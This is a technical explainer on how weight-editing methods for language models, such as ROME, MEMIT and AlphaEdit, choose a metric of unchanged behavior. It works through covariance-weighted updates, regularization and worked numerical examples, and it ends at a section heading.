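# Choosing the metric of unchanged behavior when editing neural network weights

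## Weight edits and what counts as unchanged behavior

A weight edit is a deliberate change to some of a trained neural network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the network computes. The goal is to alter one behavior and leave the others unchanged. Most research on weight edits concerns facts in language models, networks that read text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one matrix inside such a model so that it continues with "Paris" instead. The edit is only a test, and a false fact suits it because the model cannot have learned that fact in training.

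People want to edit models because facts go out of date. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a marathon record that a new runner breaks, and also mentions private data that a model memorized by accident. The reliable remedy is to correct the training data and retrain, but that means finding every passage that reflects the old fact in a huge, unstructured corpus and repeating a training run to change one answer. An edit takes far less time and computation. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 edits in six minutes on a single graphics processor, once some statistics about the model have been computed and stored.

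Changing a fact is easy, but leaving everything else unchanged is still hard. Zhu and colleagues continued training on the new facts with no other precaution, and got high accuracy on those facts and almost zero on the rest. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that weight edits consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple system that looks up the corrected fact and leaves the weights alone did better in every condition they tried. So the case for editing weights depends heavily on how well an editor can limit collateral change, meaning any change in behavior beyond the one requested.

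### Keys, values and the edit request

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers that carry a vector of numbers for each token. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step works on each token separately. The feed-forward step multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix, W. Editors usually work on W. The vector that enters W is the key, k, and the vector that leaves it is the value, v:

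v = W k

The terms "key" and "value" go back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where each neuron has its own key and value. Editing papers instead call the whole vector that enters W the key and the whole vector that leaves it the value, and they treat W as a memory that looks up a value for each key. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already used this view to edit an image generator so that it produced church towers with trees growing out of them.

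A matrix can store key-value pairs without interference if the keys are perpendicular to one another. If the keys also have length one and W is the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ, then multiplying W by k_j gives v_j, because every other term is zero. But an N-dimensional space can hold only N perpendicular keys, and a language model produces far more, so the keys overlap and the stored pairs share the same weights. Adding an update ΔW to the matrix changes the value at any key k by ΔW k, which is nonzero for most keys.

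An edit starts as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Paris), and the editor has to translate it into a key and a value. ROME gets the key k* by running the model on the subject's name after some fifty short random texts, reading off the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and averaging. For the value v*, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely when substituted at that point. No weight has moved so far. The edit request is then the equation

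(W + ΔW) k* = v*

When an edit covers many facts, their keys and values form the columns of two matrices, K₁ and V₁. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) uses this setup in its method, MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and fits the new values as closely as possible instead of requiring an exact match.

The request specifies only what ΔW does to k*, so infinitely many updates satisfy it. A closed formula can pick out the update that changes the least, but someone must first choose how to measure change.

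### The ideal, and why nobody can impose it

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) describe the ideal edit as new weights that give the new answer for one input "while keeping all other predictions unchanged". They would like to keep the model's probabilities as well as its top answers, since other software may rely on the probabilities.

An edit should not leave behavior unchanged on every other input, because a paraphrase of the edited question should get the new answer too. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) therefore defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects, and requires unchanged behavior outside it. The boundary is blurry because, as *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) argues, one changed fact implies others. If an edit moves the Space Needle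 to Paris, the tower is also in France. But Seattle built it for the 1962 World's Fair, and there is no right answer to whether the fair moves to Paris as well. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) counts such unknown consequences among the field's open problems.

Even if someone drew the boundary, nobody could list all the possible prompts, let alone compare two models on each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts run much longer. The training data would be a more manageable substitute, but it is enormous and often secret. Zhu and colleagues wrote down a constraint on the model's average loss over all the training examples that support the unedited facts, but dropped it because enforcing it would take too much computation. De Cao and colleagues used a finite set of examples to represent all other inputs.

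The layer itself can also prevent an edit from leaving everything else unchanged. If k* is a weighted sum of keys whose values must not change, any matrix that preserves those values also returns the old value for k*. The editor therefore needs a rule for whether to compromise on the new value, the preserved values, or both.

### Three stand-ins for the ideal

Such a rule, called a preservation metric, penalizes each possible update according to how much it supposedly changes behavior. Editors use three main kinds.

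One way to keep behavior unchanged is to limit the size of the update. Zhu and colleagues require ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ δ, where θ and θ′ are the old and new weights and δ is a small number. They tried both the Euclidean length and the largest change to any single weight. This limit needs no examples, because it counts behavior as unchanged when the weights have hardly moved. De Cao and colleagues object that a network is highly nonlinear, so a tiny change in the weights may produce completely different outputs on many inputs.

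Another is to penalize the effect of the update on reference examples, the preservation set. An editor can measure that effect at the model's output, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token c the probability P(c) and the edited model gives it Q(c), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

with the sum running over all tokens. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when the edited model gives little probability to tokens that the original favored. Say the original puts 0.9 on "Seattle" as the home of Pike Place Market and 0.1 on some other city, and the edited model puts 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.23, though the top answer is the same. (Swap P and Q and it comes to 0.31, so the order matters.) De Cao and colleagues limit the sum of these divergences over their reference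 set. MEND, an earlier editor that *PropMEND* (2025) builds on, learns to make updates with a low divergence on questions drawn at random from a question-answering dataset.

Measuring the effect at the edited layer, as the average of ‖ΔW k‖² over the reference keys, takes less computation. Bau and colleagues did this for images, and MEMIT does it for text. Either way, "unchanged" means unchanged on the sample, so breaking a behavior that the sample never exercises doesn't increase the measured change.

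The remaining approach is to forbid updates in some directions. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) requires ΔW k = 0 for the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, up to a numerical cutoff. CrispEdit forbids directions in which the loss on a reference dataset curves steeply. Behavior then counts as unchanged if the update uses only permitted directions, however large it is.

A toy case shows how far these rules can disagree. Let keys have two entries and let the layer return a single number. The preservation set holds two keys, (2, 0.05) and (2, −0.05). Compare update A, which adds 0.1 to the first weight, with update B, which adds 0.1 to the second:

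- A size limit gives both the same cost, 0.1.
- The average squared change on the reference keys is 0.04 for A and 0.000025 for B, so A costs 1,600 times as much.
- A rule that forbids the directions in which reference keys are large rules A out and lets B through for free.

Suppose computer code, which the preservation set lacks, produces keys like (0, 3). Update A does not change the output on code, but update B shifts it by 0.3, more than A shifted any output on the reference keys.

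### One batch or one at a time

What counts as "everything else" also depends on whether the edits arrive together or one after another. In batch editing, the editor collects all the requests and solves for one update. In sequential editing, the editor applies each update to the already edited weights, so later edits must also preserve the facts edited earlier.

Sequential editing has mostly worked poorly. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. When edits were applied sequentially, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in edit success and general language ability, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. They attribute this to how the changes accumulate in the weights. Their upper bound on the size of the weights grows linearly with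 the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods that add earlier keys to the penalty.

The gap is avoidable, though. The same paper derives a sequential rule that keeps a running sum over all the keys edited so far. After every edit, the rule produces the same weights as batch editing would, apart from rounding errors. The gap therefore comes from the update rules that the usual sequential methods use, rather than from editing in sequence.

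### Scores and tests

Editing papers report three main scores, which the MEMIT paper illustrates with an edit that changes a model's answer for Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Efficacy measures whether the model now gives "baseball" for the edited prompt, and generalization measures whether it does so for rephrased prompts. Specificity measures whether neighboring facts stay the same, such as Kobe Bryant's sport, which should still be basketball.

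In ROME's main test, efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one, and generalization is the same share on paraphrases. Specificity is the share of neighboring prompts on which the old object, which is correct for those prompts, remains more probable than the new one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME and ordinary training of a single layer both scored 100 for efficacy, but ROME scored higher for generalization (96 versus 88) and specificity (75 versus 40).

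The unedited model's specificity was only 78 because it got some neighboring facts wrong. Other papers call specificity "locality", and some define it a little differently. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) measures the percentage of unrelated prompts on which the prediction stays the same after the edit, right or wrong, so an unedited model scores 100 by definition.

The facts to edit usually come from two datasets, which *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) names as the primary benchmarks. Neither dataset tests mathematics or programming, so recent papers add general ability tests. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, among others, and CrispEdit's evaluation includes IFEval.

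- CounterFact has 21,919 false facts to write into a model, typically with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects for each.
- zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) has questions about real facts, with paraphrases; editing papers pair each with an unrelated fact as the specificity check.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- GSM8K sets grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps.
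- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs them to see whether they work.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

All of these tests are run after the edit, and each covers only its own prompts, a limit that matters most when those prompts resemble the preservation set. The metric is used earlier, to select the update. Kwon and colleagues complain that editing researchers have worked on how to preserve behavior but hardly asked "what exactly should be preserved?" For any given method, one can start to answer that question before running any tests by using the formula alone to identify which changes the metric does not penalize.

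## Why an edit has many solutions and how a metric picks one

An edit request is a system of linear equations, usually with far fewer equations than unknowns. Let the columns of K be the keys of the facts to edit, and let the columns of R be the requested changes, meaning each new value minus the value that the layer returns now. An update meets the request exactly when

ΔW K = R

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) note in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that the keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, four times as many as the values. So ΔW has 10.24 million unknown entries, while one edited fact supplies 1,600 equations and a thousand facts supply 1.6 million. If an update solves these equations, adding any matrix Z with Z K = 0 gives another solution, because Z doesn't change the outputs for the edited keys. Z can be arbitrarily large and can change the outputs for other keys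 in almost any way.

Suppose a layer takes keys with two entries and produces a single output, and we want to raise its output on the key k = (1, 1) by 1. An update ΔW = (a, b) does this whenever a + b = 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) all work. On the key (1, 0), however, these four updates raise the output by 1, 0, 0.5 and 100, respectively.

A linear system with more unknowns than equations has either no solution or infinitely many. According to *Minimum Variance Solution of Underdetermined Systems of Linear Equations* (2019), the classical remedy is to choose the solution that minimizes some function. This function is usually the solution's length, but the paper proposes using the variance of its entries instead. Different functions can select different solutions. For a + 2b = 1, the shortest solution is (0.2, 0.4), while the one with the least variance is (1/3, 1/3).

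### Editing as an inverse problem

A forward problem is to predict effects from causes, such as the image a telescope will record of a known object, and an inverse problem is to infer causes from effects. Editing is an inverse problem in which the update is the unknown cause and the change in output at the edited keys is the effect. Ling, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to the Inverse Fourier Transformation with Limited and Discrete Data*, judge inverse problems by three criteria from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A solution should exist, be unique, and change only a little when the data change a little. A problem that fails any of these criteria is ill-posed.

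An editing problem can fail all three conditions. Its solution is not unique whenever there are fewer independent keys than entries in each key. No solution exists when two facts share a key but require different changes. There is also generally no solution for 10,000 edits to one layer of GPT-2 XL, because 10,000 keys with 6,400 entries each give more equations than unknowns.

Stability fails when keys are nearly parallel. Add a second edited key, (1, 1.01), to the example. If the request is a change of 1 at both keys, the only exact update is (1, 0). If it is 1 at the first key and 1.1 at the second, the only exact update is (−9, 10). The cause is a small singular value. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, and solving the equations means dividing by them. For these two keys, they are about 2 and 0.005, so an error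 in the request can grow 200-fold in the update. Requests do contain errors, because the gradient search for the new values stops at an approximate answer. Gupta and colleagues ran into the same instability when they edited many facts at once. A matrix they had to invert was often so close to singular that the result was unreliable, so they added 0.1 to each of its diagonal entries to stabilize the inversion.

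Unlike many other inverse problems, editing has no true solution to recover. A brain reconstructed from a scan can be compared with the real brain, but for an edit there are only updates with better or worse side effects. The only way to check a preservation metric is therefore to look at what the edited model does.

### The cheapest exact update

Editors who work on a single layer mostly use a quadratic cost,

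cost(ΔW) = tr(ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

where ᵀ marks the transpose, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and A is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each key entry. For a layer with one output and a diagonal A, this is just a weighted sum of squares, A₁₁a² + A₂₂b². Setting A to the identity matrix gives the squared length of the update, which is an isotropic penalty, since it treats all directions alike. Another common choice is the key covariance C, the average of k kᵀ over the preservation set. (Strictly it is an uncentered second moment, because nobody subtracts the mean.) With A = C the cost equals the average of ‖ΔW k‖² over the reference keys, the measure that MEMIT uses.

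To find the cheapest exact update, suppose first that A is positive definite, which means that every nonzero update has a positive cost. Attach a matrix of Lagrange multipliers Λ to the request and set the derivative with respect to ΔW to zero:

2 ΔW A = Λ Kᵀ, so ΔW = ½ Λ Kᵀ A⁻¹

Putting this into ΔW K = R gives ½ Λ = R (Kᵀ A⁻¹ K)⁻¹, and therefore

ΔW* = R (Kᵀ A⁻¹ K)⁻¹ Kᵀ A⁻¹

The inverse in the middle exists as long as the edited keys are linearly independent. To see that ΔW* has the smallest squared norm tr(ΔW A ΔWᵀ), write any other exact solution as ΔW* + Z with Z K = 0. Its squared norm is that of ΔW*, plus that of Z, plus a cross term 2 tr(ΔW* A Zᵀ). The cross term is zero because ΔW* A is some matrix times Kᵀ, and Kᵀ Zᵀ = (Z K)ᵀ = 0. Z can therefore only increase the squared norm.

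With A = C, this is the update that Gupta and colleagues derive for a batch of edits, and for one fact it reduces to ROME's rank-one update. The one-key formula also solves an older problem in geophysics. In 1968, Backus and Gilbert were estimating the Earth's density from a few measurements and needed the weights **a** that minimize **a**ᵀH**a** subject to **a**ᵀ**m** = 1. Ling and colleagues give the solution as H⁻¹**m** / (**m**ᵀH⁻¹**m**), which is the edit formula with H in place of A and **m** in place of the key.

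Suppose the preservation set in the example has the covariance C = diag(100, 1), which reference keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) in equal numbers would produce. The isotropic update is (0.5, 0.5), and it changes the output on the preservation set by a mean square of 100 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 25.25. For the covariance-weighted update, C⁻¹k is (0.01, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.01, so the update is (0.01, 1)/1.01, or about (0.01, 0.99). Its mean squared change is 0.99. Both updates raise the output at the edited key by 1, but the mean squared change on the preservation set is about 25 times smaller with the covariance-weighted update.

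It does this by putting nearly all of the change where the reference keys are small. On the key (0, 1), which points in the direction the preservation set rarely samples, it changes the output by 0.99, compared with only 0.5 for the isotropic update.

A small entry in C can also arise in two ways. In the sample above, the second key entry is always small. In another sample with the same covariance, the key is about (10.05, 0) 99% of the time and (0, 10) the other 1%. The covariance-weighted update still gives an average squared change in output of 0.99, but nearly all of it now comes from the rare key, where the output moves by 9.9. The metric uses only this average, so a large change on a rare key can count the same as a much smaller change on every key.

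If every key in the preservation set has a second entry of zero, then C = diag(100, 0), which has no inverse, so the formula no longer applies. The updates with zero measured change are those with a = 0, which make up the null space of C. Of these, only (0, 1) satisfies a + b = 1. Projecting the edit onto the null space, the idea behind AlphaEdit, gives this update. Its measured change is zero, but it changes the output on the key (0, 1) by 1.

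As the second entry of C shrinks from 1 to 0, the smallest update as measured by C moves smoothly and only slightly, from (0.01, 0.99) to (0, 1), while its measured size falls from 0.99 to zero. In a real model C is usually invertible. Gupta and colleagues point out that this requires at least 6,400 independent reference keys in GPT-2 XL, and editors use far more. But the keys have almost no component in many directions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, collected about 40 million keys from Wikipedia text at one layer of LLaMA3-8B and of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The top 1% of singular values made up over 23% of the total, followed by a long tail of very small ones.

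### Asking for a little less

Exact updates inherit the instability of nearly parallel keys. Tikhonov regularization, the standard treatment for ill-posed problems, gives up exactness and minimizes the sum of the misfit and the weighted cost:

‖ΔW K − R‖² + λ tr(ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the general form that Ling and colleagues give, the penalty is the squared length of the solution after multiplication by a matrix Γ, so A corresponds to ΓᵀΓ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

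ΔW = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ A)⁻¹

MEMIT uses this update with A = C. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing long passages, derives the same formula and calls the problem ridge regression, its name in statistics.

For the same two nearly parallel keys, with A the identity and λ = 0.01, the update for requests of 1 and 1.1 is now (0.50, 0.55) instead of (−9, 10). It misses each request by about 0.05. Lowering the second request from 1.1 to 1 now changes the update's second entry by 0.05 instead of 10.

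The soft formula has an equivalent form that looks much more like the exact one:

ΔW = R (Kᵀ A⁻¹ K + λ I)⁻¹ Kᵀ A⁻¹

As λ falls to zero, the soft-penalty update becomes the exact update, which is how Kwon and colleagues connect MEMIT to the least-cost formula. Gupta and colleagues stabilize their "equality-constrained" editor by adding 0.1 to the diagonal of Kᵀ C⁻¹ K. This is algebraically the same as using a soft penalty with λ = 0.1, so the stabilized editor no longer meets its requests exactly.

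Chada, Stuart and Tong (2019), in *Tikhonov Regularization Within Ensemble Kalman Inversion*, list three ways to regularize an ill-posed problem: adding a penalty, searching only within a bounded set of solutions, and stopping an iterative solver early. The size limit of Zhu and colleagues is an example of the second.

### The penalty as a prior belief

The penalty also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose each row of ΔW is drawn from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance Q, and the requested changes carry independent Gaussian errors of equal variance. The most probable update given the request is then the Tikhonov solution with A proportional to Q⁻¹, which penalizes changes most in the directions where the prior variance is smallest. *Kronecker Approximations of Covariance Matrices for Solving Inverse Problems* (Sarkar, 2026) sets up seismic imaging this way, and Chada and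 colleagues describe the same correspondence for general inverse problems.

In the example, C = diag(100, 1) corresponds to a prior in which the changes to the two weights have variances of 1/100 and 1. Their standard deviations are therefore 0.1 and 1, so the second weight typically changes ten times as much as the first. If we know only that the two changes add up to 1, the best guess under this prior is that the second weight accounts for 99% of the total. The isotropic penalty corresponds to equal standard deviations, which makes the best guess an even split.

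The request fixes a + b but not a − b, so it cannot correct this prior. Rothkopf (2020), in *Bryan's Maximum Entropy Method*, shows that when data are limited, a Tikhonov penalty returns components that don't affect the fit to their default values. Here, a − b is 0 with the isotropic penalty and −0.98 with covariance weighting. More requests would fix more such combinations, but with a thousand edits to GPT-2 XL, the penalty still determines 84% of them.

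In seismic imaging, the prior has a physical basis because rock at one point tends to resemble the rock nearby. An editor who sets A = C has no comparable reason to think the right update lies where Wikipedia keys are small. The editor's prior expresses a preference about side effects, and the quality of the edit depends on whether the preservation set represents the behavior people want to keep.

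### How strong the penalty should be

If the size of the errors in the data is known, one can use Morozov's discrepancy principle to choose λ. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes this as choosing the largest λ that keeps the misfit within a set multiple of the noise level. Fitting the data more closely would fit the noise. In *Origin of the Uncurling Metric Formalism from an Inverse Problems Regularization Method*, Greensite (2022) sets the tolerance first and chooses the smallest solution whose misfit equals the noise level. λ is then the reciprocal of the Lagrange multiplier on the misfit.

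This version suits editing, where the tolerance is a matter of choice. For a single edited key, the soft update is the exact one scaled down by the factor

s / (s + λ), where s = kᵀ A⁻¹ k

In the example with A = C, s is 1.01. The edit achieves half of the requested change with a penalty of λ = 1 and 91% with λ = 0.1. If a shortfall of 10% is acceptable, the discrepancy principle gives λ = 1.01/9, or about 0.11.

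When the noise level is unknown, a common substitute is the L-curve, which *A variational mollification approach to circular deconvolution* (2026) uses to undo blurring. The method solves the problem for many values of λ, plots the size of the solution against the misfit on logarithmic axes, and chooses the λ at the corner, where the curve bends most sharply. Moving away from the corner either enlarges the solution rapidly for a slightly better fit or worsens the fit rapidly for a slightly smaller solution. The 2025 survey classes the L-curve as a heuristic and refers to the Bakushinskii veto, a theorem implying that no rule that ignores the noise level can guarantee convergence to the true solution of an ill-posed problem in the worst case.

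The L-curve would not help choose λ when editing a single fact. With one key, the misfit is 1 − p and the size of the update is proportional to p, where p is the delivered share. As λ shrinks, p approaches 1 and the size levels off, so the curve bows outward and has no L-shaped corner. A corner appears only if the update size grows sharply as λ shrinks, as it can for a batch with nearly parallel keys.

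Editors have mostly set λ by hand. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value for MEMIT. Because C is an average over reference keys, this value gives the whole preservation set the weight of 15,000 keys, while each edited fact has the weight of one. Kwon and colleagues tried five values from 500 to 30,000 and also chose 15,000.

One value of λ can't suit every model, though, because the delivered share also depends on s. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits with their editor, GEDIT, keeping λ fixed at 15,000. This was too high for LLaMA, where too many edits failed, and too low for GPT-J, where the edits badly damaged neighboring facts. Within each model, edits with a higher ratio s/λ tended to succeed more often but do more harm.

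To solve this, they fix the ratio and let λ vary from edit to edit. A ratio of 2, for instance, delivers two thirds of every requested change. This amounts to a discrepancy principle with a relative tolerance, although they derive it differently. They also added the rule to other editors, with a ratio of 1.25, and ran 10,000 sequential edits on GPT-J. The share of successful edits rose from 54.6% to 77.5% for Gupta and colleagues' editor and from 26.7% to 78.1% for HSE, but only from 83.7% to 84.1% for AlphaEdit. The scaling result behind the rule covers one edit at a time. In a batch, keys interact, so the delivered shares can differ from the target.

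### Weighting the outputs as well

So far the cost has weighted only the inputs of the layer. A change in the layer's output may matter more in some directions than in others, because later layers amplify some and ignore others. A second matrix G, with one row and one column for each output entry, can represent this:

cost(ΔW) = vec(ΔW)ᵀ (A ⊗ G) vec(ΔW) = tr(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

Here vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector, and the Kronecker product A ⊗ G is the large matrix of all products of an entry of A with an entry of G. The two expressions are equal because (A ⊗ G) vec(X) = vec(G X Aᵀ), an identity Sarkar uses to avoid forming the large matrix. In GPT-2 XL, an unrestricted weighting of the edited matrix's 10.24 million weights would have about 10¹⁴ entries, while A and G together have about 44 million. One common approximation to a layer's Fisher information, which measures how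 fast the model's output distribution changes as the layer's weights change, has the form A ⊗ G.

One might expect G to change the cheapest update. Kwon and colleagues prove that it doesn't when the request is met exactly: for any positive definite G, the solution is still

ΔW* = R (Kᵀ A⁻¹ K)⁻¹ Kᵀ A⁻¹

The earlier proof applies almost unchanged. The cross term is now 2 tr(G ΔW* A Zᵀ), which is still zero because it contains the factor Kᵀ Zᵀ.

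We can see why by choosing output axes along the eigenvectors of G, which makes G diagonal with entries g₁, g₂ and so on. The cost is then g₁ times the input-weighted cost of the first row of ΔW, plus g₂ times that of the second, and so on. Each row must satisfy its own part of the request, so we can minimize each row's cost separately, and multiplying that cost by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum lies.

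The solution is unique only when every g is positive. If some g is zero, changes along that output direction add nothing to the quantity being minimized, so every row that meets its part of the request gives the same minimum. ΔW* is then one of infinitely many optimal updates. Kwon and colleagues' main text states that the optimum is unique even when G is only positive semi-definite, which allows zeros. Their appendix gives the correct condition, that G must be positive definite.

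For exact edits, estimating output sensitivities does not change the update. Kwon and colleagues conclude that in this family of closed-form editors, the reference text affects the update only through the key covariance, so the choice of text deserves more attention than it has received. The result has two limits that matter in practice.

The cancellation depends on meeting the request exactly. Under a soft penalty with output weighting, the update solves

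ΔW K Kᵀ + λ G ΔW A = R Kᵀ

and G stays in the equation. Along each eigenvector of G the penalty now has its own strength, λ times g. To see the effect, give the example a second output, keep A = diag(100, 1) and λ = 0.1, and let G = diag(1, 100). The update delivers 91% of the requested change in the first output and only 9% in the second. The new value then points in a different direction from the one requested, and it may no longer produce the new answer. MEMIT avoids the question because its penalty has no G, which amounts to choosing the identity. But its usual strength is far from the zero limit in which the choice wouldn't matter, judging by the failed edits that Liu and colleagues saw on LLaMA.

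The other limit is the Kronecker form, which applies the same output weights to every kind of input. Suppose that only the first output matters on inputs along the first key entry, and only the second output matters on inputs along the second. The change to the first row that incurs no penalty is then (0, 1), which leaves the first output unchanged on the first kind of input. For the second row it is (1, 0). The rows need different input weights, so no single A gives both changes. How far the cancellation can be trusted therefore depends partly on how closely A ⊗ G matches the sensitivity of a real layer.

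### When the tests use other keys

A preservation metric scores updates on the preservation set, but people will use the model on other text. Let T be the average of k kᵀ over the keys that this other text produces. The expected squared change in the layer's output on that text is tr(ΔW T ΔWᵀ), the same formula with T in place of C.

Suppose T = diag(100, 50) in the example, so the new text uses the first direction as much as the preservation set does and the second 50 times as much. The isotropic update now scores better than the covariance-weighted one, 37.5 against 49.0, which reverses their earlier order. Weighting by T itself gives the lowest possible score, 33.3.

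| Update | Change on key (1, 0) | Change on key (0, 1) | Cost under C = diag(100, 1) | Cost under T = diag(100, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.25 | 37.5 |
| Covariance-weighted, (0.01, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 49.0 |
| Projected, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Weighted by T, (0.33, 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11.6 | 33.3 |

Covariance weighting can outperform the isotropic update even when the preservation set differs considerably from actual use. With T = diag(100, t), it does so for every t below about 34. So an imperfect preservation set can still be much better than none, provided it doesn't badly underrepresent a direction that people use.

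Liu and colleagues saw something like this reversal in real models. Over 10,000 edits, they tracked how far each editor had moved the layer's outputs, on average, on the reference keys (the preservation set). Early in the run on LLaMA and late in the run on GPT-J, GEDIT had moved these outputs further than HSE had, yet the model edited with GEDIT was more accurate on neighboring facts. They attribute this to GEDIT's rule against any change in the leading directions of the key covariance.

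How bad can the mismatch get? For a single row x of the update, the ratio of tested change to penalized change is

(x T xᵀ) / (x C xᵀ)

Its largest possible value is the largest generalized eigenvalue of the pair (T, C), meaning the largest number γ for which T u = γ C u has a nonzero solution u. When C is invertible, this is the ordinary largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹T. The cost of a whole update is the sum of the costs of its rows, so the same bound holds for every update:

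tr(ΔW T ΔWᵀ) ≤ γ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

In the example, C⁻¹T is diag(1, 50), so γ is 50, and an update that scores 1 on the preservation set can score up to 50 on the other text. The isotropic update has a ratio of only 1.5, but the covariance-weighted update's ratio is 49.5, almost the worst possible. Minimizing the score on the preservation set pushes the update toward directions where C is small, and the ratio is largest in those directions unless T is small there too.

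A high ratio doesn't by itself make an update a bad choice, since the penalty may be tiny. The relevant comparison is with the best available update, and it also depends on the edited key. For the key (1, 1), covariance weighting scores 1.47 times the best possible score under T. For the key (10, 1), which is typical of the preservation set, it gives the update (0.05, 0.5), which scores 12.75. That is 13 times the best possible score of 0.98, while the isotropic update scores 0.99. For one-key edits with these two matrices, 13 is the largest possible multiple, by the Kantorovich inequality, which gives (50 + 1)² / (4 × 50 × 1).

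Anyone with a sample of the text they care about can estimate T and compute γ before editing. The corresponding eigenvector shows which direction of key space is most exposed. But γ is finite only if the preservation set covers every direction found in the other text. With C = diag(100, 0) there is no bound, because the projected update (0, 1) has a penalty of zero and a tested change of 50.

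## Weighting by key covariance: rank-one and mass editing

Covariance weighting entered model editing through work on image generators. Bau and colleagues wanted to change a rule inside a generator, for example so that it drew every church dome as a spire but left the rest of each image the same. They first considered measuring preservation as the expected visual difference between images before and after the edit, alongside a term for matching a few hand-edited examples. But when all the weights could change, the generator quickly fit the examples without learning a general rule. The approach worked once they edited a single layer and measured change in that layer's output instead of in the image. ROME later adopted both the single-layer edit and the layer-output measure, while MEMIT adopted only the measure.

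### A generator's layer as a memory

In a generator, a key is the feature vector at one position in the image, and its value is the small patch of features that the layer outputs around that position. Similar parts of different pictures produce similar keys, so changing the value for one dome's key can change domes in other pictures too.

Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the keys and values that the layer already stores. Bau and colleagues look for the matrix that fits these pairs as well as possible while returning v* for the key k*:

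minimize ‖V₀ − (W + ΔW) K₀‖² subject to (W + ΔW) k* = v*

They assume that W is already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, which means that (V₀ − W K₀) K₀ᵀ = 0. When one multiplies out the square, the cross term then vanishes:

‖V₀ − (W + ΔW) K₀‖² = ‖V₀ − W K₀‖² + ‖ΔW K₀‖²

The first term on the right is fixed. The second is the squared change in the outputs for the stored keys, which is the quadratic penalty with A = C, so every row of the update that minimizes it is a multiple of C⁻¹k*. Training doesn't really produce a least-squares fit, but the result doesn't depend on that, because directly minimizing the change in these outputs gives the same formula.

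Real generator layers include nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues took only the direction C⁻¹k* from the formula and found the multiples by gradient descent. A user copied an object from one picture, pasted it into another, and marked a few similar places to define the key. They tested the method on StyleGANv2, a generator of realistic images, with 10,000 pictures per edit. They measured unwanted change with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, computed outside the region meant to change.

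| Method | Dome pixels turned into spires | Change outside domes | Smiling faces (78% before) | Change outside the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, along C⁻¹k* | 92% | 0.02 | 84% | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 81% | 0.29 | 91% | 0.30 |
| All weights | 41% | 0.36 | 86% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels between aligned images | 70% | 0.08 | 95% | 0.32 |

The restricted update did far less damage, but it was also the least effective at adding smiles. In another test, it removed every visible watermark from 1,000 generated church pictures. The original generator had produced 64 watermarks in the middle of the pictures and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely tied to the watermark text left six watermarks.

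Both fine-tuning baselines minimized only the misfit to the examples, with no preservation term, so the comparison shows that restricting the direction helps, but not that C⁻¹k* is a better direction than, say, k* itself. The search procedure also mattered. Optimizing the multiples directly, with the same allowed directions, gave a change of 0.10 outside the domes, five times as much as in the table.

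### Image classifiers

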